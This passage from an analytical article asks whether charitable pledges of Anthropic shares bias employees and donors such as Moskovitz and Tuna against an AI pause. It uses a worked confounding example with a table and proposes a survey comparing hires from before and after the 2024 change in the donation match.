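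A list showing whether each signatory had pledged shares would have the same problem. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 400 of whom are very worried about AI. Of the worried employees, 60% have pledged shares, compared with 20% of the rest. Suppose also that half of the worried employees and a tenth of the others sign a letter calling for a pause, and that pledging has no effect on who signs.

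| | Pledged | Did not pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Very worried | 240 | 160 |
| Less worried | 120 | 480 |
| Signed the letter | 132 | 128 |
| Percentage who signed | 37% | 20% |

Pledgers sign nearly twice as often here, entirely because of who chose to pledge, though a newspaper could easily report that giving away shares frees people to speak up. Such a gap could even hide a harmful effect. If the charitable stake deterred a fifth of the pledgers who would otherwise have signed, 29% of all pledgers would still sign, compared with 20% of their colleagues.

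Anthropic could run a much better test with its own records. The match drops from 3:1 to 1:1 for offer letters from 17 May 2024 onwards. People hired within a few weeks of that date should be alike in most respects, including how much they worry about AI, but the earlier group can send far more to charity. If a charitable stake makes people resist a pause, the earlier group should be less willing to support one.

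An anonymous survey would be enough to check this, although the groups would be small. With 100 people in each group, it would probably detect a gap between 30% and 50%, but would probably miss a gap of five percentage points. It would measure only the effect of a bigger match, since both groups can pledge. Even a crude result would be better than the current arguments about motive. Anthropic has an obvious interest in knowing the answer, though it may not want to publish it.

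### The Moskovitz and Tuna transfer

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025, KSL reported. The company's founders have so far only promised to do the same with theirs. Assuming the gift was complete, Moskovitz and Tuna can't reverse it after a bad year.

It is less clear whether the nonprofit still depends on the share price, because the couple haven't disclosed which nonprofit it is, how many shares it received or whether it has sold any. It probably held most of them at least until the listing, because Anthropic had to approve any transfer before then. After the listing, the lock-up may have kept early investors from selling.

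Every $100 million of stock the nonprofit held at the March 2025 funding round price would have been worth nearly $1.5 billion at the listing. If a pause then halved the price, the nonprofit would lose about $750 million of that. So Moskovitz and Tuna still have a charitable stake in Anthropic if they have a say in the nonprofit's grants.

Other charities are already planning around the money they expect from AI. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving, the couple's grantmaker, raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, expecting "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said it might grow a lot. These plans would suffer if AI shares fell permanently, whoever owned them. But the couple's giving probably depends less on AI shares than a typical Anthropic employee's does, because Moskovitz first made his fortune at Facebook and the couple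 were giving on a large scale long before Anthropic existed.

Unlike the founders, they also don't work at Anthropic and can't stop a training run. They matter to a pause mostly through the groups they fund, some of which criticise the company or want it regulated. After the transfer, they can't fairly be accused of favouring Anthropic to enrich themselves, but they could still be accused of favouring it to protect their grant budget. To answer that charge, the nonprofit would have to sell the shares and say so.
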